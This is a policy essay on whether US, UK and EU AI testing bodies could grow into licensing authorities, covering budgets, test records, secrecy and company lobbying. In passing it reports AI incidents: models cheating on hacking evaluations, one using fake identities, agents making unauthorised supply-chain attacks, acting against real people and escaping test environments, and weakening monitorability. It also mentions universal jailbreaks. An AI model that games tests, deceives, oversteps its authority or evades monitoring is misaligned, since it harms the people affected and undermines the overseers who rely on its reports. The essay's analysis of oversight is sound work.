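In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asked why some American agencies gained new powers that politicians had been reluctant to give them. He compared the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians and interest groups let it follow its own plans even though they would prefer something else. They do so because opposing a respected agency would harm them more than giving way.

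Carpenter found that agencies earned this position when their officials had aims of their own, when the agencies could carry out difficult programmes well, and when they had a good reputation among so many groups that no single party or industry could easily turn against them. The most important officials were often bureau and division heads who stayed for many years while presidents and cabinet secretaries came and went.

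Forestry is the closest of his cases to AI testing. In the 1890s the government's forest reserves belonged to the Interior Department, while most of its trained foresters worked for Agriculture, where they had no public forests to manage. Gifford Pinchot took over Agriculture's small forestry division in 1898 and began offering advice to private landowners, who were free to ignore it. His staff gained experience and made friends in the timber industry, in universities and among conservationists. In 1905 Congress transferred the reserves, about 63 million acres, from Interior to Agriculture. A year later the foresters, who had previously been able only to give advice, were charging ranchers for the permits they needed to graze their animals there.

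Supporters of licensing could take some encouragement from this, but Pinchot had advantages that no AI testing body has. He was a close friend of President Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted the transfer. The Interior Department's land office had a poor reputation, so Congress could see who would do the job better. The reserves were also public property, so ranchers who wanted to use them had a weaker claim to be left alone than a company that wants to release its own product.

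Carpenter's other cases suggest that reputation takes a long time to build. The Post Office spent decades improving its railway mail service, and later began delivering letters to farms. Congress let it run savings accounts in 1910 and carry parcels in 1912 only after this, despite opposition from many banks and the express companies. The Interior Department, where senior officials changed often, never gained comparable freedom. CAISI is three years old and had three heads between April and July 2026, one of them temporary, so it now resembles Interior much more than the Post Office.

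AISI is in a better position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has produced tools that foreign governments use and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But its reputation is mostly among specialists. Farmers who received their letters at home knew which agency delivered them and could write to their congressman if anyone threatened the service. An AI testing body has no comparable group of ordinary users, so it lacks one of the main sources of autonomy in Carpenter's cases.

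The plan to move three of CAISI's senior people to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, could affect the centre's autonomy. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Some observers told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften its findings to suit the industry.

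Both could happen. But Carpenter argues that an agency that depends on one president's favour has influence only while he does, and that the next administration may regard its staff as political opponents. The House bill offers a safer way to gain influence, because it would keep the centre inside NIST but give its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

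### How many models could the centre test?

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, an annual budget of $10 million spent entirely on staff would pay for roughly 33 people. If they work 45 weeks a year and spend half their time on testing, they provide about 750 person-weeks of testing. That is enough for about 31 evaluations a year if each takes 24 person-weeks, for example four people working for six weeks.

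IFP's figures give a lower and more realistic estimate. Each employee costs $350,000. Other overheads add 10% to staff costs, and contracts and computing add 18% to that total, so the centre spends about $1.30 for every dollar of staff costs. A budget of $10 million therefore leaves $7.7 million for staff, or 22 people. IFP expects one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. With one for every eight, the centre would have about 20 technical people, and half their time would be enough for 18 evaluations.

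| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People and evaluations at $300,000 a head | People and evaluations with IFP's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 33 people, 31 evaluations | 22 people, 18 evaluations |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | 50 people, 47 evaluations | 33 people, 28 evaluations |
| $20 million | House bill of June 2026 | 67 people, 63 evaluations | 44 people, 37 evaluations |
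| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 90 people, 84 evaluations | 59 people, 50 evaluations |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 333 people, 313 evaluations | 220 people, 183 evaluations |

These estimates are probably too high for the larger budgets. At IFP's costs, AISI's £66 million would pay for about 170 technical staff, but the institute reported a little over 100. It also funds research grants and a wider programme of safety research, as a bigger American centre might.

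The 24 person-weeks are an assumption, and the results depend heavily on them. A quick repeat of existing tests on a slightly improved model might take a quarter as long. A full study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could take several times as long. Licensing would probably raise the average, since testers would have to document every step in case the developer challenged the result. If documentation tripled the work, $10 million would pay for only six evaluations a year.

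Annual totals also don't show the delays when several companies release models at about the same time. With 20 technical staff spending half their time on testing, the centre has the equivalent of about ten full-time testers. At that level, the staff could complete fewer than two evaluations in the 30 days that the June order allows for government access. If three developers submitted models on the same day, the staff would need more than seven weeks to evaluate all three, or under four if they did no other work.

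Under voluntary access, the centre could test one model properly and look only briefly at the other two. A licensing authority would need to test all three properly, so the legislature would have to pay for enough staff to handle the busiest months, even if some staff had less to do during the rest of the year.

With $100 million, the centre could carry out far more evaluations than the leading developers are likely to need in a year. Testing would no longer be the main constraint, and the centre could spend much of the money on other work. Its ability to run a licensing system would then depend on having people who knew how to do that work.

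### Which licensing tasks does testing teach?

Testing is only one of a licensing authority's tasks. The table compares six of the main ones with the experience staff gain from testing models.

| Licensing task | Does testing train people for it? | What the authority would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Partly: testers learn what they can measure reliably | A decision on how much risk is acceptable, and a legal process for making rules |
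| Testing models | Yes | More staff, and evidence that can withstand a legal challenge |
| Deciding applications | Very little | Officials who can weigh risks against benefits, meet deadlines and give reasons |
| Hearing appeals | No | Lawyers and reviewers who took no part in the original decision |
| Inspecting companies | Partly: testers can recognise weak safeguards in a model | Inspectors who can check security, records and whether the released model is the one that passed |
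| Enforcing decisions | No | Investigators, lawyers and penalties |

Deciding whether to license a model takes more than testing it. Suppose testers find that a new model completes 40% of difficult hacking tasks, compared with 30% for the previous one, and that the true difference could be anywhere between zero and 20 percentage points. The testers have done their job once they report these figures and explain the uncertainty. A licensing official would have to approve or reject the model by a deadline, taking into account that it might also help companies find and fix their own security weaknesses. The official would then have to treat the next developer with a similar result the same way, or explain the difference to a court.

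A good tester may be badly suited to deciding on licences. Researchers usually respond to an uncertain result by running another experiment, but a licensing authority that always asked for more evidence would approve very little. Like the British unemployment administration in Pierson's example, a testing body may become excellent at its own task and still leave the government without staff who have experience of refusing a licence.

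Work on standards is more promising, because CAISSI's guidance and AISI's work on technical standards give staff practice in consulting companies, defining terms and turning research into instructions that others can follow. But companies can ignore the guidance, and people argue less fiercely over the wording of a voluntary document than over a rule that could block a product worth billions of dollars. Officials who write voluntary guidance therefore get little practice in defending their work.

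The House bill would keep the centre's experience narrow. As introduced in June, it gives the director no "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority", and it bars governments at every level from using information that developers share with the centre to regulate the related activity. Staff could take their general skills to a later licensing authority, but that authority might have to ask the companies for the same information again. The centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it, which could discourage people who want a long career there. However, the bill allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency with additional authority.

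### The European Union granted the powers first

The European Union took these steps in a different order, giving the AI Office powers before it had shown that it could use them well. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, when the office was a few months old and had little experience of testing models. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

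The EU AI Office had two years to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers began. When the Commission launched the office in May 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, some of whom came from an existing directorate. In 2025 the office reported more than 125 staff. Many of them work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the Act, and only one of the five original units specialises in AI safety. The total is therefore not comparable with AISI's technical staff, but it includes lawyers and compliance specialists, whom a body devoted to testing tends to lack.

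The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and provides for a scientific panel that can alert the office to serious risks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on risks such as biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. Buying expertise is quicker than building it, but officials need some expertise of their own to judge contractors' work.

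The Commission has taken a gentle approach to enforcement. In the year before its enforcement powers began, it offered to work informally with companies that had signed its code of practice, which explains how developers can comply. Most of the leading American developers signed at least part of the code, though Meta refused. The Act still encourages the office to open a dialogue with a developer before demanding documents or access to a model. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

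The European case weakens the claim that a government must spend years on voluntary testing before it can regulate. A law with a delayed start can serve much the same purpose. Officials have a deadline and know which tasks to recruit for, and the prospect of fines can encourage developers to cooperate before anyone has the power to impose them.

But the people who wrote the Union's code of practice could draw on several years of evaluations by developers, researchers and the British and American bodies, and the AI Office can use Inspect and similar free tools. If every government had legislated first, there would have been less of this knowledge to share. The AI Office also offers no direct evidence about how quickly a licensing authority could learn to process a queue of applications from companies that cannot sell a model until it answers. The office has never had to do this, because it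 decides whether to act against models that may already be on the market.

An office can have legal powers and still lack enough good staff. The Commission also pays less than AI companies, and it hires many technology specialists on fixed-term contracts. A poorly staffed regulator may hesitate to use even strong powers against a developer that has better lawyers and knows far more about the model. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether this is happening in Brussels.

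If Congress passed a licensing law that took effect after two years, CAISI's technical staff would save the licensing authority some of that time, mainly in choosing tests and training new testers. The authority would still have to hire most of its decision-makers, lawyers and inspectors from elsewhere. On $10 million a year, it could not afford them without giving up most of its testing.

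## Test results and access: how information accumulates and who can use it

A testing body accumulates test results as well as staff. A licensing authority could use the results to set its thresholds, and legislators could use them to decide whether to create such an authority. Their usefulness for either purpose depends on what the developer supplies, what the testers keep and who is allowed to read it.

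### From the access agreement to the developer

American and British testers get access to models under memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend but are not normally enforceable in court. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director at the time, mentioned British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute.

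A voluntary agreement can leave open which models the testers will see, how long before release, and what they may publish. The developer and the testing body can also change its terms without a legislative vote. A law that compelled access would have to settle these points in public and for every developer, including those that have signed no agreement.

The developer then chooses what to hand over. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of two released Claude models and of a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5, meaning a copy saved during development. The developer may keep training a model after saving a snapshot, so the results may not fully describe what customers get. Testers also need both a copy with weakened refusals and the finished product, because only tests of the finished product can show what a determined user can get past its safeguards. A law could require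 developers to provide both versions and report any later changes, but it would be harder to require the informal help that a willing developer's engineers give.

An evaluation score depends on testing choices that a reader of the score cannot see. The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually gives a model ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten in about 60% of cases, so a zero on one task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. AISI has also found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, and in July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers therefore need to keep the settings and full transcripts along with the scores. Developers who volunteer for testing have little reason to dispute these details, but they would dispute all of them if a result could have legal consequences.

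Next, the testers report to the developer. Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (prompting techniques that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request). According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings like these help companies strengthen their safeguards and decide about deployment. But the company makes those decisions, and still would under an access-only mandate. A law could also require a written answer to every serious finding. That wouldn't let the government block anything, but it would create a dated record of which flaws the developer knew about and how it responded.

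### What the testers keep

The AI Security Institute's trend data show what a testing body can learn by saving its results. The institute has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. If it published them, developers could train later models on the answers, even by accident. Because it gives each new model the same kinds of task, it can compare models released years apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

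| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at hacking tasks for an apprentice | 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Length of hacking task a model could complete, in human working time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success at tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |

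These figures are already old. In the report, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 it had found that the doubling was getting faster. A licensing authority would still need a series like this, because officials can't rule that a new model is too much better at hacking than the last one without scores for both from the same test.

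A series of test results is more persuasive when the testers say in advance what they expect. In May 2026 AISI set out how AI systems might become harder to oversee, and then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Nobody could have shown this from a single test, or from tests that each developer designed for itself.

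AISI's free software lets people outside the institute extend its series of test results. Besides Inspect, the institute has released tools for testing hacking ability, for running experiments in controlling AI agents, and for reading the long transcripts that agents produce. In June 2026 it also opened up parts of the research software behind its evaluations. If a university runs a test in the same software, its results are easier to compare with AISI's. But the university has no access to unreleased models or AISI's private test questions, so it can check only part of the institute's work.

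The records are harder to use as evidence that voluntary fixes have failed. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but it also found that one leading model took an expert about 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. Supporters of licensing can point to the first finding and opponents to the second. To settle the argument, a legislator would want to know which companies had left which flaws unfixed, and for how long. The trends report lacks this information because AISI deliberately avoided comparing developers in it.

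A law could help by setting how long the testers keep their records and whether a later licensing authority inherits them. It could also restrict access. Under the House bill's limits on regulatory use, the American centre might accumulate files for years that no regulator could open.

### What reaches ministers, legislators and the public

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now plans to publish regular editions of the report. Ministers and officials also get briefings and crisis exercises that are not public.

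Information can reach Parliament and the public quickly when ministers want it to. On 29 November 2026 AISI sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. He quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' other committees, and his office published it that afternoon. In the passages he read out (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), AISI reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. It also said, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham then proposed that developers be open about risks and report incidents rapidly,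 but he did not propose a licence. He also proposed that independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies, check how developers manage the risks.

Twelve days before that hearing, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had gone further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They called AISI's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in British law, including no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

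This is close to the optimistic prediction. Legislators looked at a respected testing body, saw what it could not do and recommended stronger powers. However, the committee also cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and got into government systems, which would have alarmed MPs even if AISI had never existed. The committee can only recommend a law, and the government has so far offered principles rather than legislation.

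Committee members do not see all the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. MPs who rely on published evidence can use only what the company left unredacted.

AISI publishes two kinds of results. Its trends report combines results from many models and leaves out the details of the most dangerous tasks. Other publications name the model. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has also published an embarrassing case from its own testing, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Legislators can cite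 specific cases like these far more easily than combined results.

Compulsory access would not automatically make more of this information public. A developer that has to hand over an unreleased product will probably demand strict confidentiality in return, and the legislature may well agree. The law would therefore need a separate clause requiring publication.

### The American centre stops publishing

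The American centre used to publish results on American models too. In late 2024 it and AISI jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI's website still lists both evaluations. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on particular systems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to an AP report that ABC News carried in November.

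It is not clear when the halt began or how complete it was. AISI's website lists a joint assessment with the centre, from around 23 July, that tested the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the halt either came later or did not cover joint work. The centre had also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that summer. An American agency has less reason to protect a Chinese company's secrets, and some reason to publicise findings that Chinese models trail American ones, as the Kimi assessment found. If the centre kept publishing results only about foreign models, Congress would learn least about American companies, which are the ones it is best placed to regulate.

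The new American review process may widen this gap. It covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). In August, outsiders could not tell whether the White House would ever publish the details. In October, the president's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. These reports could give officials valuable new records, but Congress would benefit only if somebody passed them on.

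The halt suggests that records do not build up by themselves. No one has reported that the companies had withdrawn their cooperation. Even when a government runs tests and keeps the results, legislators may have nothing to cite.

### Washington asks to test first

The British series depends on American companies and, as emerged in September 2026, on the American government. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluation for the first time. On 24 September, Politico attributed this to a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg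 the next day.

Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was fairly recent, since the two countries' institutes had tested models together in 2024.

Anthropic's decision could also have been retaliation against AISI, which had found in July that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a hacking test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. The American request now seems the more likely cause, because it also applied to OpenAI and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. But for two weeks outsiders could not tell whether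 the exclusion was a security precaution or retaliation.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The administration and both companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two newspaper reports. The gap for Anthropic's model was at least 32 days, counting from Kelly's article.

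A month-long gap in access does little harm to a trend line. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by about 10% in 32 days. After a year without access, however, the newest models could handle tasks nearly three times as long as those in AISI's latest results. Even a short gap prevents AISI from finding a new model's flaws before release, and finding them is the main practical use of early access.

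A British law compelling access would only partly solve this. As the committee of MPs acknowledged, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop a company from launching elsewhere first. If the US government forbade what Britain required, perhaps through export controls, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. An American access law would not face this problem with American developers.

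### How much secrecy is justified?

Some secrecy is necessary. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, whereas crash data doesn't help people cause crashes. Testers also need to keep their questions private if they want to reuse them. Developers have a fair claim to protect unreleased products from competitors, and under voluntary access they might share less if they expected it to become public.

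These reasons justify withholding methods, test questions and unrepaired flaws much better than they justify withholding results. An attacker learns very little from a statement that a named model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks. AISI has published named results for several American models while relying entirely on voluntary access, so neither trade secrets nor security can easily explain why the American centre would need to publish nothing. It is harder to say whether the June order's classified thresholds should be published. Publishing them might show hostile states which abilities worry American officials, but it would also let outsiders check whether the government applied them consistently.

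Keeping test results secret can hide evidence for both voluntary testing and licensing. The public can't see whether developers fix the serious flaws that testers find, which would show that voluntary testing works, or ignore them, which would strengthen the case for a power to block a model's release. Secrecy still tends to favor leaving the law unchanged, because legislators need a reason to pass a new one. When results stay secret, legislators learn about flaws mostly from accidents, and they cannot tell whether testers had warned the developer beforehand.

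Testers could publish the result immediately and withhold the method until the developer has fixed the flaw, or permanently. Both countries also have legislative committees that read classified material in private. Through these committees, a few legislators could judge whether officials are ignoring serious findings, though they could not disclose those findings when debating a licensing bill in public.

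## Outside groups that gain from testing and what they ask for next

Legislators are more likely to protect a testing body if people outside government press them to. A programme can create such defenders by paying them, as when AISI funds university research, or by giving them information, such as a list of flaws that a developer's own staff missed. Some groups gain a recognised place in decisions when officials invite them to help write a test. None of these benefits depends on the government having the power to block a release, so a group can defend testing while opposing licensing.

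### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed predicting who will fight over a policy by asking whether its costs and benefits fall heavily on a few groups or lightly on almost everyone. People organise when they have a lot at stake, and mostly don't when they have little. This table applies his scheme to AI.

| | A few groups bear the costs | Almost everyone bears a little of the cost |
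|---|---|---|
| **A few groups gain** | Interest-group politics: large developers and their smaller rivals fight over a rule that helps one side | Client politics: taxpayers fund tests that help a handful of companies |
| **Almost everyone gains a little** | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must win approval so that the public is safer | Majoritarian politics: Wilson's example is Social Security |

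Voluntary testing looks most like what Wilson called client politics. CAISI's $10 million appropriation costs each American about three cents a year, too little to provoke organised opposition, while a few companies get expert help with their products. Licensing would move the issue into entrepreneurial politics, because those companies would bear the main burden and the benefits would go to a public that is hard to organise. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled campaigner who could mobilise the public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s.

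George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives a reason why established companies might want licensing after all. It argues that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over who may enter the market is one of the things they most want. Stigler noted that the American aviation regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, and found that they tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so faced more competition from lorries.

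A licence can keep out newcomers even if officials treat every applicant alike. If testing and documentation cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the rule if it expected the smaller one to give up.

But Stigler's argument fits AI less well than it fits airlines. An airline with a certificate could keep flying its routes, whereas a developer would need approval for each new model, and the queue would delay the market leader as often as its rivals. A large developer might therefore prefer compulsory testing with a firm deadline, which would impose much of the same fixed cost on newcomers without the risk that the developer's own models would be refused.

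### OpenAI and Anthropic want different things

OpenAI asked for licensing before either government had a testing body. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw those licences. By March 2025 the leading companies had shifted from begging for regulation to talking confidently about growth and beating China, according to Axios (2025), which interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

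In June 2026, OpenAI again proposed compulsory rules, this time without a licence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making the American centre permanent, with more money, faster hiring and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. Once the centre is ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Its job would be to evaluate models and recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model but would have to publish the findings and its response. The proposal is close to an access-only mandate, with an added duty to publish.

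Altman made the same case in Washington that week. He wanted more money and scientists for testing at the Commerce Department, and wanted Congress to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, then, OpenAI supported the centre but asked that nobody be given the power to block a release.

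The plan also limits how long the tests could delay a launch. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. With its present staff, the centre would probably miss many of those deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that how binding the plan is depends on decisions the plan postpones. It also pointed out that the plan does not define "severe risk", although several of the duties depend on that term.

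Companies that submit to testing could also gain customers. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using advanced AI systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Developers that already work with the centre would easily meet this requirement, while a newcomer or a foreign developer could lose access to a large buyer. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks, so that companies would have to meet one set of requirements instead of several.

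By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, and wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI's list included a requirement that models pass alignment tests before deployment. Lehane, however, described this as a requirement OpenAI had introduced for itself, before wider internal use of its Astra model, and did not propose that a government agency administer it.

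A few days later, Lehane endorsed the independent audits in a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, and it supported only parts of the bill. The company has changed its position considerably on who should examine its models, but much less on who should be able to stop them.

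Anthropic has gone further towards supporting a power to block model releases. In 2025 it supported laws that required companies to be open about their safety practices. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks had arrived and that AI regulation should now follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In its policy framework of the same month, Anthropic (2026) accepts that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It offers legislators options including fines and bans on further releases, and allows them to start with lighter measures.

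The framework includes options for limiting this power. One would let an agency act only after a specific violation, for example if an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Another would require the agency to go to court for every remedy.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill, obtained by Politico, that Anthropic later circulated among lawmakers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. If they found a model that could use a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control to cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure around 50 people, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who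 would decide whether to stop the release.

The draft bill would create a power to block particular models without requiring developers to get approval for each release. It would also prevent any other federal body from suspending a model's development or use. A company that has already dealt with the Commerce Department's much broader export controls may prefer a narrow power held by a judge. The bill could give the government clearer legal authority to block models but less freedom to use it.

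Anthropic's plan relies less on the testing body than OpenAI's does. Private evaluators would do the first round of work, although the June framework expresses the hope that a government agency could eventually supplement or even replace them. Both companies have given the American centre access since 2024. If contact with testers determined what a company wanted next, the two companies' demands should have become more alike.

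Critics see self-interest in both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Stanciuc similarly said of OpenAI that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Anthropic's proposed thresholds weaken the charge somewhat, because its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. For a developer earning $500 million, the $20 million in the earlier example would be 4% of revenue, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't put it out of business. But a start-up that raised enough money to challenge the leaders could cross the spending threshold before it had many customers.

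### Smaller developers and open models

A power to block releases would be hardest on developers of open-weight models. A company that keeps control of its model can add safeguards or withdraw it after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A cautious official would therefore have more reason to refuse it.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in July 2026 to urge American policymakers not to restrict open models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). A company's size is therefore a poor predictor of whether it opposes restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to all kinds of developers and gains when there are more developers. Microsoft also gives the American centre access to its models, so opposing broad limits on open models does not imply opposing tests. OpenAI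 has also signed a letter in favour of open models, and Lehane warned against turning safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name".

Smaller companies also worry about who will write the rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and noted that some competitors had pushed back, including the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere has a testing agreement with AISI. A small developer may willingly let a government examine its models and still suspect that a national standard would follow its largest rivals' methods.

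### Evaluators and contractors

Private evaluators have an interest in compulsory audits, which would guarantee them customers. OpenAI proposes annual audits and periodic technical assessments of the largest developers. The centre would certify the assessors and give grants to new ones. Anthropic proposes funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, so that they do not depend on the company they are examining. It also suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, because a company that can choose its own evaluator may choose a lenient one.

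These proposals make evaluators uncertain allies for a government testing body. They gain if the centre certifies them and pays for their early growth, but lose business if it becomes large enough to do all the testing itself. A power to block could also help them, since Anthropic's draft bill would let their findings start a court case, but that power would expose them to lawsuits and pressure from the companies. Evaluators have no common position on it. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests models, has signed a public letter calling for binding standards.

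Scale AI is the clearest example of a company whose interest in government testing grew out of its dealings with the testing body. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the idea of working together came from Scale's contact with the American centre when the centre was new (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The two signed a joint research agreement, announced in February 2025. Under such an agreement, an agency can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so Scale's reward is influence, reputation and perhaps later contracts.

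The first result, published in October 2026, was a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Experts wrote 600 questions that could come from an honest chemist or from someone trying to make a weapon. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often answered even after identifying a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

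Fenkell said that Scale could easily build tests like this "over and over again" in any field the government cares about, and that policy decisions belong to the government. So Scale wants more testing but takes no side on blocking, which makes sense for a business that sells to both the government and AI companies. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Scale would probably welcome licensing if it increased demand for tests, but it has little reason to campaign for it.

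### Campaign groups and security agencies

The strongest demands for government control come from groups that receive nothing from the testing body. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", require independent audits and leave states free to add their own rules.

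The letter does not explicitly ask for power to block a model's release. A government could enforce a binding standard that way, but it could also fine the developer after release. The letter also doesn't mention the American centre, CAISI, and would allow a different agency to set the standards. Supporters of CAISI can count on these groups to want more testing, but not necessarily at CAISI.

Campaigners and companies can still agree on audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that signed the letter, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that requires them (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026). A joint campaign for audits would be much easier to organise than one for licensing, which OpenAI probably wouldn't support.

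Security agencies gain early knowledge of what new models can do, which helps them protect government systems and perhaps attack foreign ones. They may not need CAISSI for this. The June order gave the National Security Agency the main role in deciding which models to cover, but OpenAI would prefer the centre's civilian scientists to be in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The agencies' views on licensing have to be inferred from what officials do. The White House asked to see new models before AISI saw them, which suggests that officials care a great deal about early access. A public licensing process, with published reasons and appeals, might be less convenient for them than quiet requests that companies find hard to refuse.

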